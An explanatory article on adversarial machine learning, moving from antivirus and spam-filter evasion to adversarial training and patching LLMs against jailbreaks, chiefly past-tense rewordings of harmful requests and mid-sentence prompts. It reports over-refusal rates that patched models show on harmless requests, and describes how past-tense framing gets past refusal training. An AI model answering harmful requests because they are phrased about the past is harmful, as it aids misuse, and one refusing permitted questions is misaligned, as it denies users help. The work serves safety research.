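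### New files every day

Malware writers now produce hundreds of thousands of new files a day. AV-TEST (2019), a German testing institute, counted 376,639 new samples a day in 2018, and its *Malware* page now lists over 450,000, including programs that are unwanted but not strictly malicious. *The number of the year* (2025) reports that Kaspersky's products detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, up 7% on the year before. These figures count files, not new ideas, and one polymorphic program can account for many of the files. Kaspersky's figure also excludes any malicious files its products missed.

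Independent tests nevertheless find that antivirus products perform very well. AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026) reports that 12 products blocked, on average, 100% of 334 malware samples found in circulation. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products and marked down those with many false alarms. Seven earned the top award, according to the laboratory's *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026).

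These results are much better than those of 2004, but the test was easier than Christodorescu and Jha's. The samples are malware already in circulation, not variants made to get past a particular product. There are also few of them, so a product that stopped all 334 could still be missing nearly 1% of similar malware.

### What signatures are still good for

Modern antivirus products still use signatures, among many other methods, because attackers reuse so much code. Without signatures, anyone could download an old virus and release it again unchanged. Christodorescu and Jha describe six versions of the 2003 Sobig worm, A to F, each only slightly different from the one before. Song and colleagues found that many polymorphic engines still contained a copy of the shellcode from one famous early tutorial.

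A hash lookup stops this kind of reuse with very little computation and almost no false alarms. It also leaves fewer files for slower methods, such as emulation, to examine. It forces attackers to keep making new copies, which may partly explain AV-TEST's observation that many samples are active only for a short time. But automated rewriting makes new copies easy to produce, so signatures do more to hinder people who reuse other people's malware than those who can modify it.

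The same reasoning applies to rules that match known jailbreaks. They can stop people who copy a prompt from the internet.

### Blocking a sample and closing a class

The defences that lasted longer rely on something an attacker cannot change so easily. One example is a signature that describes the flaw an attack exploits instead of the attack itself. Any input that triggers the flaw then matches, however the attacker has disguised the rest.

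Behavioural detection looks at what a program does when it runs. The system in *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks* runs incoming data in an emulator and looks for actions typical of shellcode, so it doesn't need a signature for each attack. Attackers have responded by using tools built into Windows, because this activity is harder to distinguish from an administrator's. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026) reports that security products may catch such attacks only once they are under way.

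Cloud reputation uses a virus's polymorphism as evidence against it. The scanner sends a file's hash to the antivirus company, which checks how many other computers have the same file and how long it has been around. A popular program has the same hash on millions of machines, while a freshly rewritten virus has a hash nobody has seen before. The drawback is that new software from small developers looks equally unfamiliar.

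Code signing goes further by blocking programs by default. A developer attaches a digital signature to a program, and an operating system such as the iPhone's refuses to run anything without a valid one. Changing a single byte makes the signature invalid, so a virus can't insert itself into a signed program without being noticed. Code signing also avoids the problem in Cohen's proof, because the operating system only has to check who approved a program, not whether it is a virus. Attackers can still steal a signing key, as the makers of the Stuxnet worm did, or exploit a flaw in a signed program.

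Changes to the operating system can remove conditions that a whole class of attacks depends on. Shellcode attacks of the kind Song and colleagues studied must direct the program to the injected code, so the attacker has to guess where that code will be in memory. Many systems now randomize memory addresses, which makes guessing much harder. They also mark memory that holds data as non-executable, so injected code won't run there, whichever decoder it uses. Attackers adapted by stringing together pieces of code already in the program, but this takes more skill and often a second flaw that reveals the addresses.

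The Melissa virus spread through macros, small programs inside Word documents. For years, scanners blocked Melissa and its variants one signature at a time. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in documents from the internet, which obstructed every macro virus, including ones nobody had written yet. Many attackers switched to other file types.

Closing a class of attacks in this way requires a rule that the computer can enforce without judging intent, such as "do not run code from this part of memory". Language models cannot enforce such a rule internally because they have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, but developers can enforce one around the model. For example, if an e-mail assistant cannot send messages, a hidden instruction to forward private mail will fail however it is worded, but the assistant also cannot send the messages its user wants.

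## Training a classifier against its opponent's best reply

Defenders mostly improved spam filters and antivirus scanners by patching them after an attacker found a way through. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) instead worked out how a spammer would best respond to a given filter, then built a filter that allows for that response. The same idea underlies adversarial training, which developers now use on language models.

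### The game between filter and spammer

Dalvi and colleagues describe a message by its features, such as whether it contains a particular word. They mark malicious messages + and innocent ones −.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | a message, with features *x*₁ to *xₙ* |
| *y* | the true class of the message, + or − |
| *C*(*x*) | the filter's verdict on *x* |
| *A*(*x*) | the message the spammer sends in place of *x* |
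| *Vᵢ* | the filter's cost of measuring feature *i* |
| *W*(*x*, *x*′) | the spammer's cost of changing *x* into *x*′ |
| *U*_C(verdict, truth) | the filter's payoff |
| *U*_A(verdict, truth) | the spammer's payoff |

Each side tries to maximise its average payoff:

filter: Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) · [*U*_C(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − Σ *Vᵢ*]

spammer: Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) · [*U*_A(*C*(*A*(*x*)), *y*) − *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*))]

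*P*(*x*, *y*) is how common each kind of message is before anyone alters it, and Σ *Vᵢ* runs over the features the filter measures. The spammer can't alter other people's mail, so *A*(*x*) = *x* for innocent messages.

In the experiments, the filter gained 1 point for each e-mail it classified correctly, lost 1 for each spam it let through, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam delivered. Measuring an e-mail's features takes almost no effort, so the experiments did not test the part of the model that accounts for that effort.

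The filter begins as ordinary naive Bayes and blocks a message when blocking has the higher expected payoff. If wrongly blocking a message has a payoff of −10, the filter blocks when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. On the logarithmic scale that naive Bayes uses, the threshold is 1.7.

Suppose that 1,000 in every million spam messages have the same features as a certain sales pitch, and that 25 in every million legitimate messages do. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the odds are 40 to 1, a log-odds of 3.7. The spammer has to lower this by at least 2.0 and has three changes to choose from:

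| Change | Reduction in log-odds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add the word "thesis" | 1.3 | 1 |
| Add the word "seminar" | 0.8 | 1 |
| Reword the offer | 2.2 | 5 |

The lowest-cost solution is to add both words, for a total cost of 2. Delivery is worth 20 to the spammer, so the spammer adds them. Dalvi and colleagues call the result the message's minimum cost camouflage. With thousands of features, finding it becomes a hard combinatorial problem, but rounding the log-odds gives an approximate answer quickly.

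Say that 10 in every million spam messages and 2 in every million legitimate ones already contained the pitch and both words. An ordinary filter puts the odds at 5 to 1 and delivers the message. The improved filter instead adds up all the spam that the spammer would have turned into the message it has received:

*P*_A(*x*′ | +) = Σ *P*(*x* | +), over every *x* for which *A*(*x*) = *x*′

The 1,000 messages with the original pitch should now arrive padded, along with the 10 that had those words anyway. The odds rise to at least 1,010 to 2, or 505 to 1, so the filter blocks the message.

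The calculation assumes that the spammer plays well and so never sends the unpadded pitch, which leads the filter to treat any message in that form as legitimate. It therefore lets through the 25 legitimate messages in every million that the ordinary filter blocked. But it would also let through spam from anyone who hadn't changed their pitch, and Guerra and colleagues found that many spammers keep using old methods.

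### Results and assumptions

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam and 2,412 legitimate. The table shows how many spam messages got through when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10.

| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
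| Add up to 200 characters of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Padding got all the spam past the ordinary filter. Against padding, the improved filter missed about as much spam as a filter that wasn't under attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well against synonyms but still caught about two-thirds of the spam.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer knows every weight in the ordinary filter. The spammer doesn't know the filter has changed, while the filter's designers assume the spammer makes the best possible move. Nobody has tampered with the training data, and each side moves only once. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess.

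They also ran the game for several rounds, retraining a model of the filter on each new batch of mail. The improved filter stayed ahead of ordinary naive Bayes, but its average payoff kept swinging between two values. Words the spammer used for padding became suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

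### Attacking with test messages alone

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker has one blocked message, one delivered message and a way to submit test messages, such as an account on the same mail service.

The attacker turns the blocked message into the delivered one, one word at a time. At some point the classifier's verdict has to flip, and the word changed at that step is one that affects the verdict. The attacker also starts from a message that gets through and makes it more like the original spam, undoing changes and replacing two changes with one wherever the result still gets through.

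Lowd and Meek proved that when no such step remains, the message contains at most twice as many changes as the fewest that could disguise it. The proof covers linear filters, which add up a weight for each word, and counts every change equally. The attacker can find this disguise without reconstructing the filter, which is harder. Even working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

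In tests on filters trained on Hotmail messages, the attack did better than its theoretical guarantee. More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none needed more than 50% more. A disguise typically took 23 to 34 changes against naive Bayes and 10 to 12 against the maximum entropy filter.

The attack typically used 9,000 to 25,000 test messages when the attacker worked from a list of 1,000 words, and between 119,000 and 261,000 with a 23,000-word dictionary. A provider might notice that many, but Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and say that an attacker with some knowledge of spam could use far fewer. In 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, the attacker never found a first word that mattered. The filters also stayed the same throughout, and Lowd and Meek leave open whether what an attacker learned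 from one version would help against the next.

### Retraining until no new attack turns up

If attackers can search for weaknesses automatically, so can defenders. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned this into a procedure that works with any classifier:

1. Train the classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious example, have a simulated attacker find its best altered version against this classifier.
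3. Add every altered version that is not already in the data, labelled as malicious.
4. Retrain and go back to step 2. Stop when step 3 adds nothing.

Training a classifier against its opponent's best reply is a formal version of patching a system until nobody can find new attacks. The process must stop eventually if the number of possible messages is finite, and in the experiments it usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

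Li and colleagues proved what the defender has at that point. "Loss" here is the training penalty for wrong verdicts, plus a small penalty for complexity:

lowest achievable loss under attack ≤ final classifier's loss under attack ≤ final classifier's loss on the enlarged data

The second inequality holds because the enlarged data includes the attacker's best reply to every malicious example. The right-hand side therefore includes the penalty for each of those replies, and the other attacks can only add to the total. If the final classifier classifies all the enlarged data correctly, the simulated attacker cannot get any of the original malicious examples past it.

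The loop ends when the attacker has no *new* reply, even if an old one still works. A classifier too simple to separate the attacks from innocent mail will keep making the same mistakes, and retraining on those attacks again won't help. The right-hand side is then large, so the bound guarantees very little.

The result also covers only the training examples, so a new spam message with a new best disguise may still get through. It applies only to the simulated attacker, whom Li and colleagues model as balancing a more innocent score against a penalty for each change. For a linear filter with continuous features, a computer can find this attacker's best reply exactly. For most other classifiers it can only search approximately, and Li and colleagues point out that the result no longer applies if real attackers find better solutions. They prove a weaker version for a search that starts from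 many random points, with an error term that shrinks as the search becomes more reliable.

The defender also has to keep every attack found so far. The proof no longer holds if the defender removes some of the added examples, or gives them less weight to restore the original balance of the data. The filter in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game learned only from the latest batch of mail, so its opponent could return to old words.

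On spam and images of handwritten digits, retrained classifiers stayed accurate under attack almost regardless of how easily the attacker could make changes, and they lost little or no accuracy on unaltered data. Most of these tests used the same kind of attacker as the training, but one used attempts by people who had tried to get 10 spam and phishing e-mails past a filter. Li and colleagues trained a classifier against a model of these people's behaviour, and it caught more of their actual messages than an ordinary classifier did. However, the people were much weaker opponents than the automated attacks, and 10 e-mails are too few to establish how the method would do against professional spammers.

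### The worst perturbation of an image

Research on image classifiers took the idea further. A network that recognises photographs almost perfectly can fail when someone changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example and the change a perturbation.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to defend against every perturbation below a certain size, instead of against particular attacks. They expressed this as a single problem:

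min over θ of E₍*x*,*y*₎ [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image and *y* for its correct label. The loss *L* is high when the network gets the image wrong. *S* is the set of allowed perturbations δ, and E is the average over all images. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss the most. The defender then solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the loss is small for every perturbation in *S*, no attack within *S* can succeed.

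Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation. A quick one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then changes every pixel by the full allowed amount in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the directions each time and moving the image back into *S* whenever it leaves.

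The choice makes a large difference. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* compares three versions of one network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker could change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by up to 8. The table shows the share of images each version classified correctly.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
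|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second network failed on every image under PGD, a worse result than with no defence at all, so testing it only with FGSM would have been misleading. It classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, a sign that it had learned to recognise the perturbations. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow range of examples that a network can overfit to them. PGD also reliably defeats networks trained on ready-made perturbations borrowed from other networks.

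Training on PGD attacks gave the network real protection, though it still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and ended with very similar losses nearly every time. This gave them some reason to think that other attacks that follow gradients would not do much better, but it did not prove that no worse perturbation exists.

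The protection also depended on the size of the perturbation. A network for classifying handwritten digits kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack within the size limit used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded that limit. The network had learned to ignore changes in brightness below a threshold, which apparently matched the training limit.

Scores have risen since. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network with 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network first on RobustBench, the public ranking for this task. More computing power and better artificial training images helped, but the 2024 study found signs of an upper limit. People failed to recognise many of the attacked images that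 the network got wrong, so some of the perturbations in *S* evidently change what a picture appears to show.

*VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust CIFAR-10 networks are still 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unattacked images than ordinary networks of the same design. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, robust networks classify between 26% and 64% of attacked images correctly, even though the attacker may change each colour value by only half as much as on CIFAR-10.

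### Robust to one kind of change, weak against another

Limiting the change to each pixel is one way to define *S*. Another is to limit the total change across the image, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels a lot. A third is to allow small rotations and shifts. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one network could resist several of these kinds of change at once.

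Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some tasks, no classifier can withstand both types of attack. In these tasks, the data contains one strong clue to the right answer and many weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue can withstand tiny changes spread over all the clues, but one large change to the strong clue defeats it. Adding up the weak clues instead protects a classifier against one large change, but leaves it vulnerable to tiny changes to all of them together. For one task of this kind, they showed that every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

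Results on real images are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against small changes to every pixel classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. When the attacker could choose for each image between small changes to every pixel and large changes to a few pixels, accuracy fell to 16.4%. When the choice was between small changes to every pixel and rotations, accuracy fell to 8.7%.

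Training against both kinds of attack recovered most of the lost accuracy. A network trained on small changes and on large changes to a few pixels reached 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could use either. Networks trained on only one kind reached 71.0% and 66.2%, respectively, against that kind, so a single network could have reached 66.2% if the two kinds of robustness did not conflict. In most of the experiments, covering several kinds of perturbation added 5 to 10 percentage points of error.

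Even this assumes that the attacker uses one kind of perturbation at a time. The network trained on small changes and rotations scored 65.7% against an attacker who could pick either, but 56.0% against one who combined a weaker version of each. An attacker who combines methods can therefore succeed more often against a defence that covers each one separately.

On handwritten digits, a network trained against three kinds of perturbation seemed to resist all three when the attacks followed gradients, but attacks that didn't need gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. Training had made successful perturbations harder to find without making the network much more robust. The network had again learned to ignore changes below a threshold. The gradient is zero below that threshold, so PGD had no gradient to follow and missed perturbations that would have worked.

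The problem persists. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of perturbation and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

### Why text is harder

Despite these difficulties, the image problem is clearly defined. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and *S* lets each of them move up or down by at most 8. That allows about 10^3,780 perturbations (17^3,072), but the problem is still manageable because the gradient shows how to adjust all 3,072 numbers at once and a computer can instantly check whether a perturbation is allowed. Most allowed perturbations also don't change what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same.

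Text has no obvious counterpart to *S*. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't move a word slightly in the direction of the gradient and expect to land on another word. The number of changed words is also a poor guide to meaning. A rule that allowed up to three changed words would permit adding "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning, but exclude a paraphrase that replaces every word and keeps the meaning.

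Many models of spammers assumed that a disguise was harder the more features it changed. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik showed that such models underestimate attackers, who can replace "money" with "cash" or swap two letters with almost no harm to the message. They suggested grouping interchangeable words and treating each group as a single feature. This often beat more elaborate methods on one collection of e-mail but did relatively poorly on another, and it requires someone to decide in advance which words are interchangeable.

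Spammers have to make a sales pitch, and every change risks making it less persuasive. Someone trying to jailbreak a chat model can use any text that produces the answer, including the same question in the past tense. The set of allowed changes would then have to contain every prompt that asks for the forbidden information, however indirectly. To check whether a prompt belongs in that set, a computer would have to recognise a harmful request in any form, which is the ability refusal training is supposed to give the model.

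Developers can still run a version of the retraining loop on a language model by using an automated attacker to write prompts, as Google and OpenAI have done. But if the attacker stops finding new jailbreaks, there may still be others it failed to find. Li and colleagues' proof requires an attacker that always finds the best reply, and no one knows how to build one for text.

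## Teaching a model to refuse questions put in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense study, which first appeared in July 2024, is an unusually clean test of a patch against one attack pattern. The attack changes only the grammar of a request, from how people do something to how they did it. The patch consists of examples of that change, and the test uses requests that were not in the patch.

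### How often the past tense worked

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JBB-Behaviors, a public collection covering ten kinds of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each request 20 times as a question about the past. They counted an attack as successful if the model being tested gave a harmful reply to at least one of the 20 versions.

Three judges assessed the replies. GPT-4 rated each from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. Llama-3 70B, a model from Meta, labelled replies safe or unsafe. The third was a simple program that checked for typical refusal phrases. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

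| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Past tense (phrase check) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 70% | 39% |
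| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 79% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 77% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 82% | 56% |

Allowing 20 tries per request accounts for only part of the increase. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense question worked on 57% of requests. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, three tries would have worked on about 92% of requests, but 20 tries worked on only 88%. The attack succeeded on nearly every request about hacking, fraud or economic harm, but less often on requests about harassment, disinformation or sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the last three kinds of request contain more conspicuous words, which alone often trigger a refusal.

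The future tense was less effective than the past tense on every model tested. Refusal training may have included more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may treat questions about history as less harmful than questions about plans, but the study does not establish which explanation is correct.

The judges differ by up to 42 percentage points on the same model, and another study suggests that GPT-4's figures are too high. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same judging instructions to GPT-4o mini and compared its verdicts with people's on 330 answers to various jailbreaks. GPT-4o mini counted 138 answers as successes, but people agreed on only 55 of those and found 73 successes in all. The answers were hard to judge because none were outright refusals, and GPT-4o mini is a weaker judge than GPT-4, so the original study's error rate was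 probably lower. Still, all three judges in that study recorded a large increase for GPT-4o.

The developers of R2D2, a research model, had used adversarial training to protect it against strings of characters that a program finds by optimisation and adds to a request. That training evidently didn't protect it against past-tense questions, though R2D2 also answered 23% of direct requests, so its defences were weak to begin with. Strings of this kind, optimised on another model, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1% of those to GPT-4o, according to the Llama-3 judge. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that developers can patch newer models against known attacks and still leave them open to new ones. The rate for GPT-4o may also be low because the strings transferred badly to it.

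The two o1 models, OpenAI's first to reason at length before answering, did little better than GPT-4o. But many of their answers were too general to help an attacker much. OpenAI had also put input filters in front of these models, which blocked 78% of direct requests on average but only 27% of past-tense ones.

### Fine-tuning on past-tense refusals

To patch the gap, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. They kept the other 50 requests for testing. Because a model trained only on refusals might refuse almost everything, they mixed in ordinary conversations. They varied only the number of these conversations, so refusals made up 2% of the training data when there were about 19,000 of them and 30% when there were about 900.

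They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success (GPT-4 judge) | Past-tense success (Llama-3 judge) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The 5% mix stopped the attack completely in this test, but it raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 3% to 22%. Larger shares of refusals gave no further protection and nearly tripled over-refusal. The 2% mix cut attack success by about two-thirds and added only three percentage points of over-refusal. Llama-3 8B had a similar attack success rate, 27%, but refused 19% of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more training data to improve the trade-off further.

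These results show that the model did not just memorise the 50 requests in its training data. But one model, following one set of instructions, wrote the past-tense questions for both training and testing, so the two sets were probably similar in style. With only 50 test requests, a result of 0% is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the patched model on other rewordings, such as the future tense, or against an attacker who adapts to the patch. They also did not report how often it refused harmless questions about history. A model that learned to treat the past tense itself as a warning sign would wrongly refuse many of those questions, and a test of ordinary requests could miss the problem.

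### Why refusal carries over to languages but not tenses

Refusal training carries over from English to other languages, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute to how models process text. Earlier research suggests that models trained mainly on English represent other languages internally in much the same way as English. A refusal learned for a harmful request in English would then also apply to the same request in French.

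Changing a question's tense changes its meaning, so a model needs separate representations of "how do people do this" and "how did people do this" to answer ordinary questions correctly. If its refusal examples are nearly all in the present tense, it may link refusal only to the present-tense representation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed this as a hypothesis but did not examine the models' activations to test it.

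If they are right, refusal training teaches the model to refuse requests that resemble its training examples, rather than to follow a general rule against giving out certain information. Resemblance here depends on the model's own representations, not on what a person would consider similar. Developers could easily miss such a gap because the two questions look almost identical to them.

The o1 results suggest that a model can also identify a request as potentially harmful and still answer it. In successful attacks, summaries of the models' reasoning included the possibility of harm, but the models often answered because the request referred to the past. Answering questions about the past is reasonable in many cases, such as when students and journalists ask how people committed crimes or spread propaganda. A patch therefore has to teach the model how much practical detail to give, which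 the tense of the question does not determine.

### Finding the parts of the model involved

In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the cause inside four open models. They focused on attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. A model such as Llama 3.1 8B has about a thousand of them.

Their method has three stages:

1. Compare requests that the model refuses in both tenses with requests that it refuses only in the present tense. Trace which heads contribute to each outcome, and keep those involved only when the past tense gets an answer. This left between 7 and 11 heads per model.
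2. Learn a set of multipliers that turn parts of those heads' output up or down so that the model refuses. The model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Fine-tune the model on refusals with the multipliers in place, then remove them. The aim is for the model to learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the heads the attack exploited.

Switching off the selected attention heads lowered the success rate of past-tense attacks by 4 to 13 percentage points, while switching off random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2. In Llama, a simple classifier using the output of a single head distinguished past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. These results modestly support the idea that tense has its own representation, which affects refusal.

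Park and colleagues also repeated the earlier fine-tuning experiment with refusals making up 5% and 30% of the training data. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate of past-tense attacks. The second is the over-refusal rate, which is how often the model refused harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful.

| Model | No patch | 5% refusals | 30% refusals | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
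| Llama 3.1 8B | 42%, 29% | 21%, 51% | 3%, 80% | 8%, 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51%, 13% | 47%, 39% | 0%, 99% | 8%, 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38%, 71% | 0%, 89% | 0%, 95% | 19%, 88% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28%, 44% | 21%, 58% | 8%, 92% | 9%, 69% |

Training on a mix with 5% refusals had stopped the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo but barely helped Qwen. One likely reason is that Park and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples for Llama and Qwen, so 5% was 50 refusals, compared with 394 in the original experiment. With 5,000 examples, the same mix stopped the attack on Gemma, but Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell from 72 to 43.

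ASGuard avoided that loss of knowledge, and on three of the models it caused much less over-refusal than the 30% mix. Park and colleagues say it minimises over-refusal, but that is hard to reconcile with the results for Qwen, which refused 13% of the harmless prompts before ASGuard and 71% after. The test is deliberately difficult, but a user whose innocent question sounds alarming would notice the change.

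As a control, Park and colleagues applied the last two stages to ten random heads in Llama. The success rate of past-tense attacks fell to 5%, lower than with the selected heads, but over-refusal rose to 89%. Locating the right heads therefore limited over-refusal but did not make the patch block more attacks.

Park and colleagues then tested whether the tense patch helped Llama against attacks it had not been trained on. The attacks' success rate fell from 15% to 1% for optimised strings of characters, and from 30% to 15% for requests rewritten in formal logic. Versions of ASGuard built specifically for those attacks did about as well, at 1% and 13%. This suggests that a patch for one pattern can generalise to others, but the result comes from one small model. That model had also become much more likely to refuse in general, which may explain some of the protection, since a model that refuses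 two-thirds of harmless prompts that sound alarming will probably refuse many attacks too.

The past-tense figures are weaker evidence than the original study's. Park and colleagues drew their training examples and their past-tense test from the same 100 requests and describe no held-out test set, so part of the improvement could be memorisation.

### Later models

The gap also appeared in models released after the original study. OpenAI (2025) included past-tense questions when it tested Anthropic's models alongside its own, using 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released ten months after the study, resisted most of the older tricks but were most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's o3 was more resistant, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more consistently. OpenAI does not give success rates for the past tense alone, and both companies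 had relaxed some external safeguards for the tests.

OpenAI's examples also show that it can be hard to decide what counts as a failure. In one, both Claude models explained how people had promoted racism in the past, listing discriminatory laws, segregation and propaganda. OpenAI treated this as a successful jailbreak, but much of what they wrote could have come from a school history book. In another, OpenAI's o4-mini described how restaurants had deceived health inspectors, in practical detail that a dishonest owner could copy.

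Image generators have this weakness too. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that repeated past-tense attempts succeeded on 83% of requests to Google's Nano Banana Pro and 67% of those to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Another table in the paper gives an average of only 62% across three models, including a less protected one, so the exact rates are uncertain. The future tense was again less effective.

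Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought detecting harmful answers would be easier than patching a model against every question that might produce one. OpenAI later switched to grading the answer itself for GPT-5. This follows similar reasoning and should make the tense of the question matter less.

The success rates from 2024 are a poor guide to the leading language models of 2026. Huang and colleagues tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell with newer releases. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested a similarly simple attack, a single persuasive rewording with no retries, but does not report on the past tense. The rewording succeeded in 3.0% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4% on Fable 5, far below the 57% for one past-tense question to GPT-4o, although the requests and judges differed. The rate was 7.6%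 on the newer Fable 5.1, so resistance to simple rewordings does not necessarily improve with each release.

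## Training on some kinds of attack and testing on others

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested their patch only on past-tense questions, the same kind of attack they had used in training. Experiments that test patches on attacks left out of training have had conflicting results. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, taught a model to refuse some kinds of unfinished prompt and found that most other kinds then worked slightly better. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, protected models against several families of jailbreak using only 15 plain harmful requests.

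Two more studies help explain the difference. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) also trained on plain requests. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained on one family of attacks and tested on new requests from the same family. All four studies patched open models much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

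| Study | Models patched | Harmful training examples | New in the test | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B | 1,000 unfinished prompts with three kinds of ending | Seven other kinds of ending | Static |
| Obidov and colleagues | Five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B | 15 plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks, optimised strings, rewrites by an attacker model | Static and adaptive |
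| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | 5,000 plain requests | The same three families | Static templates and automated searches |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and 8B, gpt-oss-20b | 100 role-play jailbreaks | New requests, also in role-play | Static and adaptive |

### Prompts that stop mid-sentence

An incomplete-prompt jailbreak is a harmful request that breaks off mid-sentence. Kim and colleagues found that models often finish the sentence, including the harmful content, and refuse only afterwards. They sorted the cues that invite a continuation into nine kinds, such as cues that introduce a method or an example, and applied them to 210 harmful questions.

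They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse such prompts immediately. The training prompts had three kinds of ending, including two of the nine listed. After training, only one of those two was clearly less effective. One of the seven kinds left out of training also became less effective, but most of the others succeeded more often and delayed the refusal for longer. The same training made Qwen3 4B produce harmful text more often and damaged its writing.

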